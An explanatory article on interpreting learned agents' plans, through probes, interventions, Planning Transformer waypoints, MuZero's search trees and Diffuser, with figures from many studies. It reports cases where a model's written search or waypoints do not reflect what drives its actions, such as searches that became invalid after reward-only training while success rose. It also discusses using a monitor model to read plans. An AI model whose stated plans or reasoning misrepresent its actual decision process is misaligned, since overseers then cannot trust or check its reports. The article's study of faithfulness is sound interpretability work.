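# Reading a learned agent's plan: plan representations, plan visualisations and attention maps as guides to what it will do

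## What is a learned agent's plan, and where can it be found?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in an environment, observes the results and uses them to choose its next action. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that book flights are all agents. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that an agent also uses this feedback to adapt how it acts. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training, by trial and error or from recordings of others, so there is no set of rules written by a programmer that shows what it will do. One way for people who build or supervise such an agent to find out is to look at its plan.

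A plan here means a representation of the agent's own future actions, states or subgoals. Some learned agents write a plan down before they act, some draw one, and some carry one in their internal computations, where it can't be seen without special tools. An observer who reads the plan may learn what the agent is about to do over many steps and why, or may learn neither.

### A robot in a maze

For example, a simulated robot might have to cross a maze made of a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some open and some walled. At each step the robot moves up, down, left or right, and it earns a reward (a number) only when it reaches the goal cell. The *state* is the layout of the walls, the goal and the robot's position at one moment.

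Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring the most total reward. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. A policy can assign a single action to each state or, as Saulières (2026) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a probability to every available action. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is usually written π(a|s). When a robot follows its policy through a maze, the sequence of states and actions it passes through is called a *trajectory*. Crossing the maze might take eighty moves, with no reward until the last. That makes it a *long-horizon task*, one whose success depends on many successive actions, often with reward only at the end.

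In most current agents the policy is a *neural network*, a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands to billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. The network takes in the observation as numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and outputs action probabilities. The numbers it computes in between are its *hidden activity*. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers through mazes towards a piece of cheese. At one point about halfway through, that network computes 32,768 of these numbers from a single observation of a maze, and none of them is labelled.

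Language models, and a growing share of robots, use a kind of network called a *transformer*. It works on a sequence of *tokens*, such as words, pieces of words, numbers or moves, and combines information across them using weights called attention. To give a transformer a maze, someone has to write the maze as a sequence of tokens. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The input lists the start (0 2), the goal (1 0) and two walls (1 2 and 2 0), with every word and number a separate token. The output lists the cells of the path (0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0).

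### Why the next action is not enough

Suppose the robot's policy outputs only its next action. At the starting cell, an observer reads "up, 70%; right, 30%". These probabilities are accurate but nearly useless for predicting an eighty-move crossing, because small uncertainties accumulate. A forecaster who gets each move right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all eighty right less than 2% of the time.

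A policy needs a state as its input, and an agent's future states are unknown. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) point out in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that, for this reason, even someone with full access to the policy cannot directly compute the distribution of future actions. An observer with a perfect simulator could simulate the agent's future behaviour. Such a simulator exists for a toy maze but not for a city street, where the observer must rely on a *world model*, a learned and therefore imperfect model that predicts what the environment will do after given actions.

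A second difficulty is that the same move can serve different ends, so even a perfect forecast of the next move may not show which end the agent is pursuing. The network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the old corner. The two routes are identical up to the junction where they split, so the moves made before the junction cannot show which route the network is taking.

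Many agents also compute a *value* for each action, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, use a small counterexample to prove that the missing purpose cannot, in general, be recovered from these values. In their example, the agent starts by going to an upper or a lower branch, and each branch can end in a reward of 2. Both first actions and the starting state therefore have a value of 2, which doesn't show which branch the agent expects to take. In the maze, two equally short ways around a block of walls create the same problem, because the value includes only the total reward and not the route. Their remedy is to keep a second record during training, of the states the agent expects to visit, and to update it in step with the values.

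### Three places to look

The easiest place to find a plan is the agent's own output. An *explicit plan* is one that the agent is built to produce in a readable form before it acts. The maze robot could print a list of waypoints, draw a line across a map, or write "go round the long wall, then head for the corner". A plan written out in words like this is called *stated reasoning*, or chain of thought. A transformer can also produce *planning tokens*, which are extra items in its sequence that stand for predicted future states or subgoals. The Planning Transformer does this. Robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions now use several such formats. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several systems, including one that describes subtasks, objects and motions in words and another that generates pictures of how the scene should look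 later. The paper's own system condenses the decision into a few numbers and feeds these to the part of the network that produces the movements. This plan also comes before the action, but a person needs some additional way to interpret the numbers.

Other agents search before they act. MuZero, a game-playing agent from 2019, uses a learned world model before every move to try out many *rollouts*, which are simulated sequences of future actions and states. The rollout that the search visited most often is a natural candidate for the agent's plan, but the agent is not committed to it. Chung and colleagues point out that MuZero searches again at each step and may then choose different actions. Discarding the current plan in the middle of a task and making a new one is called *replanning*.

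The third place to look for a plan is the network's hidden activity. Some agents are given no world model and have no output set aside for plans, only a network that turns observations into actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside such an agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle set in a small maze.

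An explicit plan is easy to read, but the network may barely use it when computing its actions. A plan in hidden activity is part of the computation that leads to the action, but an observer can read it only with a tool that can give misleading results.

### Reading hidden activity with a probe

The usual instrument is a *probe*, a small model trained to read one chosen piece of information from hidden activity. Say the question is whether the robot will turn left at a junction ten moves ahead. A researcher runs the robot through several thousand mazes, records the hidden activity ten moves before the junction, and notes afterwards which way the robot turned. The probe then learns to get from the recorded numbers to the turn, and the researcher tests it on mazes that it has not met. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it computes

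ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the hidden activity, W and b are the numbers that the probe learns, and g converts the resulting scores into a prediction ŷ.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, cross mazes written out with one token per cell. Their probes predicted what a cell contained from its coordinates and the model's hidden activity. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified 39.1% of cells, and a somewhat larger, nonlinear probe 75.7%. The resulting map showed roughly where the agent and the goal were but was poor on walls. Another probe recovered the model's upcoming moves more often than chance.

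Such a probe establishes that the information is present in a form that a small model can extract, but not that the agent uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives several reasons for this distinction. The probe may have learned to detect something that is merely correlated with its target. For example, if the robot usually turns towards the goal, a probe that reads only the goal's position will seem to read the coming turn. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later layer. Finally, a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself. Hidden activity that records the walls, the start and the goal contains everything needed to solve the maze, so the probe could work out a plan that the robot never had.

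Researchers have good ways to guard against the probe working out the answer itself. They keep the probe small. They also train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's, a difference called selectivity. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the puzzle, to see how much it could work out without the agent's help. But no baseline of this kind, however strict, can show whether the rest of the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the information inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

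### Changing something and watching

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a plan, an input or hidden activity, made to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the cheese-seeking network, Mini and colleagues identified eleven groups of hidden numbers that track the cheese, each laid out as a 16-by-16 grid over the maze. They set one number in one grid to a high value and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The network often headed for the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese, though they could not make it visit some spots.

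They also ran a controlled version in 200 mazes, replacing the eleven groups with activity copied from another maze. The most likely action at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the network uses the numbers in these groups as a record of where the cheese is. These numbers are clearly not the whole mechanism, though, because moving the actual cheese redirected the network more reliably than any of the edits did.

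A researcher can also remove information from the network instead of copying activity in. If a linear probe reads a property along the direction w, then subtracting (h·w/‖w‖²)w from the hidden activity h erases the information that probe used. If the robot then gets lost, the erased information probably mattered, provided the erasure did no other damage. If the robot carries on as before, the researcher can conclude much less because, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same action by another path.

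Arghal and colleagues' probes could read the map from the hidden activity of the language model in the text mazes, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses what the probes read there to choose its actions. When the researchers swapped hidden activity at single layers, at the kind of positions where the probes had read the map, the model's actions stayed the same. The actions changed only when the researchers swapped activity in all layers at once, either at the tokens of the maze itself or at the token just before the action.

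### Four questions for any plan

So "the agent has a plan and we can see it" runs together several claims, each with its own test.

A plan is readable if a person or a probe can turn it into a definite statement about future moves, places or subgoals. To test whether it predicts behaviour, one compares it with the trajectory that follows and checks whether it does better than a forecast made from the maze alone. To test whether it causes behaviour, one has to intervene, for example by redrawing the line on the map and seeing whether the robot follows the new one. To test whether it helps people, an experimenter shows the plan to one group but not another and compares how well each group foresees the robot's behaviour. A plan, a text or a map is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the action. A plan can predict well without being faithful. In a maze with a single route, for example,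 it can match every step of the robot even if the policy doesn't use the plan and chooses its moves from the positions of the walls. Cercola and colleagues argue more generally that a plan affects behaviour only when it carries information about the decision that the observation does not already provide.

In a real maze experiment, the tests' results differ in another way. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained transformers to solve 30-by-30 mazes by first writing out a search and then giving the path. The written search follows A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, and lists each cell the algorithm considers with its estimated cost, so a program can check every line. One model learned from 500,000 mazes with their correct searches. On new mazes of the same type, it found a valid path 79.9% of the time, and in 97.7% of those cases the written search was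 valid too. For a second model, the researchers shuffled the training data so that each maze came with the search from an unrelated maze. This model found a valid path 83.3% of the time, although none of its written searches was valid.

The second model's search passes the reading test easily, since every entry names a cell and a cost. It fails as a forecast because it follows a search through a different maze, while the path printed below it is usually right. Writing out the search still helped, since a model trained to give paths without one solved only 10.0% of the mazes.

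Training a model on correct searches doesn't ensure that its searches stay valid after further training either. Valmeekam and colleagues took a model that had learned from correct searches on a more open type of maze and trained it further, rewarding only correct paths. Its success rate rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. An observer who had checked the searches before the further training and then relied on them would have noticed only that the model was solving more mazes.

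## How do planning tokens produce a plan that can be drawn?

The transformers in Valmeekam and colleagues' mazes generated a search as text before giving a path. The Planning Transformer generates a shorter list of ten places where it predicts it will be later. A reader can plot these places on a map of the maze and join them with a line. Clinton and Lieck (2024) introduced the agent in *Planning Transformer* and claimed that such plans make an agent's long-horizon decisions easier to interpret.

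### An agent that predicts only its next action

The Planning Transformer extends an earlier agent, the Decision Transformer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated reinforcement learning as the task of continuing a sequence. Their setting is *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out for itself. Each recording becomes a sequence of tokens:

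R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, R_T, s_T, a_T

Besides the states and actions, the sequence contains the *return-to-go* R_t, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the recording. The network learns to predict each recorded action from the tokens before it. After training, the user sets the first return-to-go to the result they want, for example 1 for success. The network outputs an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go before the next step.

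Chen and colleagues illustrate this with shortest paths on a small graph. Their network learned only from random walks, but it produced optimal paths when they prompted it with the highest possible return. They also tried training the network to predict future states, but this brought no improvement, so they left state prediction out. The standard Decision Transformer therefore shows an observer only its next action.

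It also has trouble with long tasks. A slightly wrong action puts the agent in a state that resembles its recordings a little less, so its next action is likely to be a little worse. This is called *compounding error*. Suppose each action adds one centimetre of deviation and existing deviation grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps the agent is 1.7 metres off course, and after 300 steps almost 19 metres. Clinton and Lieck argue that the agent needs checkpoints where it can correct itself.

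AntMaze is a standard test of this ability, in which a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk through a maze to a goal. According to *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026), the agent receives 27 numbers for the positions and velocities of its body parts, along with its own coordinates and those of its goal, and it controls the torque at eight joints. The reward is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. In the comparison by Clinton and Lieck, the Decision Transformer scores 0.0 in all but the smallest maze.

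*Waypoint Transformer* (Badrinath, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the large maze, fewer than 5% of the recordings that pass through either the start or the target region continue into the other. The agent therefore has to join pieces of different recordings to make a whole route. A separate network predicts where the ant should be about 30 steps later, and the policy steers the ant there.

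A corridor of cells shows why a nearby target helps. Suppose the recorded agent stands still 80% of the time and steps forward 20%. A policy that imitates it with only the far end as a goal also steps forward 20% of the time, because the goal is the same in every recording and adds no information. Now suppose the policy's target is the cell that the recorded agent occupied K steps later, and this is the next cell along. Exactly one of the K actions was then a step forward, and each is equally likely to have been the one, so the policy learns to step forward with probability 1/K, which is 50% for K = 2.

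### From a recording to ten tokens

Clinton and Lieck replaced the single waypoint with a sequence, and used one transformer to predict both the plan and the actions. A program makes the example plans by picking ten time steps from the future part of a recording and turning the state at each one into a planning token. In AntMaze, each token keeps only the ant's x and y coordinates, so the plan is easy to draw. In FrankaKitchen, where a simulated robot arm does jobs such as opening a microwave, no small set of numbers clearly summarised the state, so each token holds the whole observation and an action.

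The program then subtracts the current state from every token, so that each token gives a displacement instead of a place on the map. Clinton and Lieck think this helps the network generalise. A left turn in one corner of the maze looks the same, in relative terms, as one in another corner.

The tokens go in before the first action:

start, goal, R₀, s₀, p₁ − s₀, …, p₁₀ − s₀, a₀, R₁, s₁, a₁, …

During training the goal is simply the last state of the plan. The network has one output for actions and another for planning tokens, and training reduces a weighted sum of their errors:

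L = α·L_action + β·L_plan

L_action measures how far the predicted actions are from the recorded ones, and L_plan does the same for the predicted future states. The two losses are usually weighted 0.5 each. The plan in each training sequence comes from the recording, so it lists places the ant went on to visit, which makes it useful for predicting the actions.

In a live run the future is unknown, so the network has to fill in the plan itself. The plan starts as ten tokens of zeros. The network runs ten times, and each time the program writes one more predicted token into its slot. The network outputs its first action only after all ten slots are filled. It does not search, because it generates a single plan and does not compare it with others.

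The network produces a new plan from the ant's current state after a fixed number of steps. Clinton and Lieck found that frequent replanning made the agent more accurate but required more computation. They give a range of 10 to 50 steps between plans and list 10 in their settings. At that setting, a run of 500 steps uses 50 plans.

### One plan on a small map

If a recording shows the ant walking from (2, 1) to (8, 1), turning left and continuing to (8, 11), its path is 16 units long. A plan with four evenly spaced tokens has waypoints after 4, 8, 12 and 16 units, at (6, 1), (8, 3), (8, 7) and (8, 11). Subtracting the starting position from each waypoint gives the tokens (4, 0), (6, 2), (6, 6) and (6, 10).

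To draw the plan, a program adds the ant's position back to each token and joins the points. With the ant at (2, 1), this gives the original waypoints. If the network produced the same tokens with the ant at (20, 5), the line would run through (24, 5), (26, 7), (26, 11) and (26, 15).

The drawn line differs from the ant's path even when every waypoint is correct. Between (6, 1) and (8, 3), the line cuts the corner and passes through (7, 2), where the ant never walked. If the corridors are one unit wide, that point is inside a wall. So a drawn line can cross a wall just because the waypoints are too far apart, whereas a waypoint inside a wall is an error in the plan.

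The spacing of the waypoints also affects the agent's performance. If the ant pauses at the corner for half of the recording, even spacing by time puts half of the tokens at the corner, while spacing by distance ignores the pause. Logarithmic spacing puts more waypoints near the start, for example after 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. In the large maze, Clinton and Lieck got a score of 82.3 with logarithmic spacing by distance and 81.3 with even spacing by distance. With spacing by time, the scores were 60.6 (logarithmic) and 47.4 (even). In the kitchen, even spacing by distance did better than logarithmic spacing by distance, scoring 71.3 compared with 32.9.

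Storing absolute positions instead of displacements lowered the score from 82.3 to 51.6 in the large maze and from 71.3 to 42.7 in the kitchen. Adding actions to the tokens helped in the kitchen but lowered the maze score to 71.1. In the maze, at least, coordinates without actions were the easiest plan to draw and also worked best.

### How much the plans help the agent

Clinton and Lieck trained their agent three times on each task and tested each version in 100 runs. The AntMaze score is the percentage of runs in which the ant reaches the goal, and the kitchen score depends on how many of four jobs the arm completes. HIQL, in the table, learns one policy for choosing subgoals and another for reaching them.

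| Task | Decision Transformer | Waypoint Transformer | HIQL | Planning Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, U-shaped | 42.2 | 71.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| AntMaze, medium | 0.0 | 66.7 | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| AntMaze, large | 0.0 | 72.0 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| AntMaze, ultra | 0.0 | – | 52.9 | 34.9 |
| Kitchen, partial | 31.4 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 25.8 | 70.9 | 67.7 | 71.3 |

Comparing the agent with the Decision Transformer is a weak test of the plans, because Clinton and Lieck had also added a goal token and tuned the settings. They therefore tested their own agent with plans disabled. In the medium maze, it scored 41 without plans and 85.4 with them. Plans also made a large difference in the kitchen task, but only a slight one for a one-legged hopping robot, whose task needs little foresight.

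This is good evidence that having plans helps the ant reach its goal, but weaker evidence that the ant follows the line on the map. In Valmeekam and colleagues' mazes, models that had learned to write searches from unrelated mazes also did far better than models that wrote no searches.

Badrinath and colleagues tested the Waypoint Transformer using waypoint networks with larger and larger prediction errors. The ant's score in the large maze barely changed at first, then fell to between 35 and 45, roughly what the agent scored without waypoints, so the content of the waypoints mattered. But they judged by eye, from maps of 100 runs, that the waypoints corresponded to the ant's route.

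### Two pictures

Clinton and Lieck support their claim that the plans are interpretable with two drawings from the large maze and an attention map. Each drawing shows the ant's actual path, the goal and the plans. In one, the ant reaches the goal along a path that closely matches a plan from the beginning of the run. In the other, the ant gets stuck at a wall that its plan passes through. They conclude that the network had wrongly inferred that the best route crosses the wall.

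The picture of the failure is the more interesting of the two because someone watching only the ant might not guess what went wrong. The diagnosis is plausible, but the picture doesn't prove it. Clinton and Lieck found that a main cause of failure in AntMaze was that the agent froze in states unlike those in its recordings, and they added random noise to its actions to get it moving again. An ant with a bad plan may have got stuck for that reason rather than because of the plan. Straight lines between distant waypoints can also cross a wall, as in the example above.

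Clinton and Lieck suggest that a second model could read the agent's plans and stop it before it carries out an unsafe one. This would work only if the plans match the agent's behaviour in ordinary runs, including runs that nobody would choose for a figure.

### How to measure a drawn plan

A simple measure is the average distance from each waypoint to the nearest point on the path:

D = (1/n) · Σᵢ minₜ ‖pᵢ − xₜ‖

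Here p₁ to pₙ are the waypoints in map coordinates and xₜ is the ant's position at step t. A program could compute D for every run. It should keep plans from the start of a run separate from later ones, because a plan made ten steps before the goal is much easier to get right.

A small D is impressive only if the route was hard to guess, and in AntMaze it may not be. The ant learned from recordings with random starts and goals, but every test run starts at the bottom left of the maze and has its goal at the top right. After watching a few successful runs, someone could draw one line between those corners and use it as a forecast for every other run. Clinton and Lieck report that the ant is biased towards the top right corner and does worse with random goals. An ant with this bias would often end up near the fixed line whatever its plan contained.

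The useful measure is therefore how much the plan improves on the fixed line, for example 1 − D_plan/D_line. If the waypoints are on average 0.5 units from the path and the fixed line is 0.6, the plan has removed only 17% of the error. Failed runs would be the best test, because the fixed line is wrong in those runs and a good plan could still be right. More varied goals would also help. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats AntMaze's mostly fixed goal as a limitation and relies mainly on OGBench, a broader set of tasks.

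Neither number measures whether the plan steers the ant. Testing that would require swapping the plan. In a maze with two routes to the goal, a researcher could insert a plan for the route the ant was not going to take, leave the goal unchanged, and count how often the ant switches. The researcher would have to repeat the swap every time the network replans, or the network's own plan would return after ten steps. The result is hard to predict from the design, because the network also receives the goal and the ant's current state when it computes an action, and these might be enough to choose the action without the plan. Clinton and Lieck report no distances, no comparison with a fixed guess and no swaps.

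### What later agents put in their tokens

Canesse, Petitbois and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation with QPHIL*, divide the maze into numbered zones and represent a plan as a list of zones. If a recording passes through zones 1 1 1 2 2 3 3 3 4 4, the program shortens it to 1 2 3 4. A transformer learns to predict these shortened lists. Training pushes the network to put positions that are far apart in time into different zones, even if only a thin wall separates them. An observer can colour the zones on a map and read the route from it.

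QPHIL's design also ties the ant more closely to its plan. The policy that moves the ant receives only its current state and the next zone, not the goal, until the ant has passed through the last zone on the list. In the ultra maze, the ant reached the goal in 70.3% of runs without replanning, about twice the Planning Transformer's rate. Canesse and colleagues compare agents by how often they reach the goal, but the zones would also make it easy to check whether the ant visits them in order.

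In *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer* (2025), the readable tokens come from a separate planner that works with explicit symbols. The planner supplies a subgoal, such as picking up a key or moving to a named cell, and the transformer produces the actions. In the maze experiments of *Reasoning as a Distribution*, the plan is a shrunken picture of the solution path, flattened into 144 numbers. The experiments compare an agent that can generate different plans for the same maze with one that computes a single plan and one that has no plan. All three have the same backbone network, training data and output for moves, so the comparison is cleaner than one made by switching off part of a finished design.

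Some newer tokens cannot be drawn without further work. In one version of the planner in *HorizonFlow* (2026), each token consists of a number that fixes its place in the plan and sixteen learned numbers that describe a subgoal. In *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026), a network generates a chain of such learned subgoals, from the farthest to the nearest, and then the action. The network receives the final goal at every stage. Choi, Lee and Seo chose this design because, when there are two separate networks, the lower one pursues whatever subgoal it receives, even a wrong one. The choice is sensible, but an agent that can correct for a bad subgoal is harder to predict from its subgoals.

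### Later measurements

Several agents from 2026 come with some measure of the gap between a plan and what follows it. *ZeroVLN* (2026) describes a navigation agent that turns movement requests into short paths. Over 1,000 requests, the evaluation measures the distance and angle between the agent's predicted movement and a reference path. It covers only the first four steps and is meant to compare the agent before and after a stage of training. A close match would show that the agent carries out its immediate request, but not where it will be a hundred steps later.

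The robot in *UniTrackPLA* (2026) checks its plan as it moves. It predicts eight waypoints and, for the first four, an encoded version of what its panoramic camera should show on arrival. After each waypoint it compares the prediction ẑ with the actual view z:

d = 1 − cos(ẑ, z)

The robot continues to the next waypoint as long as d is small. A large d indicates that the target, the surroundings or the robot's own state has changed, and that the rest of the plan may be out of date. Unlike the Planning Transformer's fixed interval, d shows an observer that the plan has stopped matching events, though only after the mismatch has occurred. The robot makes a new plan after four waypoints even if d stays small.

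A closer match between plan and path does not necessarily improve the agent's decisions. *Plans Are Not Executions* (2026) studies driving systems that choose among several candidate plans, which a controller then carries out imperfectly. Replacing each candidate with the path the controller would actually drive greatly reduced the geometric error but only marginally improved the ranking of the candidates.

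### Swapping the waypoint

Other robot systems still rely on pictures to show that the plan guides the robot. *Coarse-to-Control* (2026) describes a robot model that, like the Planning Transformer, produces planning tokens before its action tokens. To make the plans for training, a program divides the robot's future movement into chunks, adds up the movement within each chunk and records whether the gripper ends up open or closed. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, plans covering the next 160 steps raised average success from 96.45% to 97.90%. The paper's evidence that the arm follows the plan is an attention map and a drawing in which the decoded plan points towards the target before the arm moves.

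*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a controlled swap experiment with simple point agents that move through a maze towards a target. For 20,000 pairs of start and goal, it replaced the goal with either the midpoint of a shortest route or a point off the route at the same distance from the start. It then measured the cosine between the agent's new and original actions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Midpoints largely preserved the action, with an average cosine of 0.789, while points off the route changed it, with an average of −0.072. These waypoints came from a map of the maze, not from the agent's own plan, and because they replaced the goal, the agent had no other target to follow.

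An agent also has to learn what a waypoint means. In a cube-moving task in *Topological Necessities* (2026), a controller's score fell from 79.6 to 12.8 when it was given waypoints that a person could easily read but that it had never trained with.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, tested waypoints that a robot model had written itself. One part of their model writes each waypoint as a target position for the arm, a gripper state and a duration. A second part, the executor, turns the waypoint into movements, and it also receives the camera images and the instruction. The researchers erased the target by replacing it with the arm's current position and kept every other input the same. Because the executor starts from random noise, its movements vary a little anyway, and this variation served as a yardstick:

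S = (change in movement after erasing the target) / (change in movement after redrawing the noise)

S was 0.6%, so erasing the target made almost no difference to the movements. Swapping the main camera image gave an S of 281%, and swapping the instruction gave 158%. In 500 simulated runs of long tasks, the arm succeeded 91.0% of the time with or without the targets. An observer could easily have missed this, because the planner and the executor had learned from the same demonstrations, so a drawing of the waypoints might well have matched the arm's path.

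Xie and colleagues explain that training did not force the executor to use the waypoint, because the images and the instruction already contained the information it needed. The Planning Transformer's action output has a similar relationship to its goal token. When Xie and colleagues fed the target directly into every layer of the executor, S rose to 348%, but success fell to 15% because the executor relied so heavily on the target that it made too little use of the images to correct its movements. A high S therefore does not show that an agent makes good use of its plan.

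Their final version adds noise to the targets during training, sometimes leaves them out, and limits the direct route to the early, coarse stage of generating a movement. In this version, S was 42.6% and success rose to 96.2%. Erasing the targets lowered success by 7.4 percentage points, which is clear evidence that the arm used them, although Xie and colleagues trained each version only once. The arm still completed 88.8% of the runs without any targets, using the images, the instruction and what was left of each waypoint.

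## What can an observer see in agents that search, simulate or sketch ahead?

The robot arm that Xie and colleagues tested could do its job without the waypoints it had written. MuZero depends more on its plans, because the search that produces them also chooses the move. But MuZero searches through positions that exist only as numbers inside the network, and these may not correspond to anything an observer could see on a board or screen.

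### How MuZero searches

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions, which neural networks learn together:

s⁰ = h(o)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the recent observations o into a hidden state s⁰. The function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action a, and outputs a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The function f takes any hidden state and outputs a probability for each action (p) and a value (v). The program can simulate a rollout by applying g repeatedly, without being given the rules of the game.

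The search arranges these rollouts as a tree of possible moves that starts from s⁰. In each simulation, the program walks down the tree, and at every position it takes the action with the highest score:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after action a, P(a) is the probability f gave it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all actions at that position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. When the walk leaves the known part of the tree, g and f evaluate one new position, and the result updates the averages for the actions that led there. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then chose its actual move according to how often the search had tried each one.

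Suppose that after 100 simulations the search has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.6, and move B 20 times, with an average of 0.5. It has never tried move C. If f gave the three moves probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%, their scores are about 0.71, 0.67 and 0.25, so the search tries A next. At this rate, it would run several hundred more simulations before first trying C. An observer who finds no branch for C therefore can't conclude that the search tried the move and got a bad result.

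The search may also matter less than the tree suggests. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the trained agent played Atari games well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following f alone, and that going beyond about 100 simulations brought no further gain. An observer can check whether the search changed a particular move by comparing the action f ranked highest before the search with the one MuZero chose after it.

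### Turning the hidden positions into pictures

MuZero trains on stretches of recorded games. The program feeds the real actions through g for five steps and adjusts the networks until the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities fit what happened. It never compares the hidden states with the real positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since the networks don't have to use capacity on details that don't affect the outcome. But it also means that the search tree has no pictures of the positions it covers. Beyond the first move, the search has no list of legal moves, and it can continue past the end of the game.

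Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network that turns each hidden state back into an image of the game. They did this for Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder had little effect on how well the agents played.

In the board games, the decoded pictures were accurate for the first few simulated moves and blurry by the twentieth. Even so, when Guei and colleagues simulated whole games from the opening position, the decoded positions stayed close to the actual game. In the Atari games they stayed close for five steps, the length of the rollouts in training, then drifted. Errors were worst for small moving objects. In Breakout, where the player hits a ball with a paddle, the ball was missing from the decoded picture even before any simulation.

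A ball missing from the decoded image is hard to interpret, because the hidden state may lack its position or the decoder may have failed to learn to draw something so small. Training the decoder also pushes the hidden states to hold visual detail, so an ordinary MuZero, trained without a decoder, may hold less of it. These networks were also small, with two or three processing blocks compared with sixteen in the original MuZero.

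One decoded Gomoku tree contains a stone placed on an occupied point, and a line in which White completes five in a row after Black has already won. The decoder produced blurry boards for these impossible positions, but the values were hardly affected. The predicted winner was still Black after White completed five in a row, and in a test on 500 games the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

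He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the predicted rewards instead of the pictures. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they added up the rewards the world model predicted and compared the sum with the total reward from the real environment. The error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily up to the longest they tried, which were ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout.

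MuZero's model gets less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero still plays well because its search averages value estimates over many positions, so estimates that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. In Go, averaging the values along a rollout gave a much smaller error than using a single value. But averaging has limits. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, while scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations.

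A move can be sound even if the line of play behind it is partly unrealistic. An observer can put more trust in the move at the top of the tree and the first few replies than in anything twenty moves down. Chung and colleagues found that the search is a good guide to what MuZero will do for the first few moves.

### Plans refined from noise

An agent builds a rollout one step at a time, so each error carries over into the next step. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, an agent that generates all the steps of a plan at once. Diffuser treats a trajectory as a table with one column per time step, where each column holds a state and an action. It generates this table the way image generators produce pictures.

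During training, the program adds random noise ε to recorded trajectories, a little in some cases and a lot in others. The network receives the noisy trajectory τⁱ and the noise level i, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖²

To make a plan, the program starts with a table of noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a clean trajectory is left. In a maze, the start and the goal are given in advance. A second network can estimate the total reward of the unfinished plan, and the program adjusts every step slightly to raise that estimate.

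This procedure doesn't check that each state can follow from the one before. Suppose half of the recordings pass a block of walls on the left and half on the right. A network with slightly inaccurate noise estimates can produce a line in between that is as smooth as either route but runs through the block. Diffuser's plans contain every step, unlike the Planning Transformer's widely spaced waypoints, so a line through a wall is an error in the plan itself.

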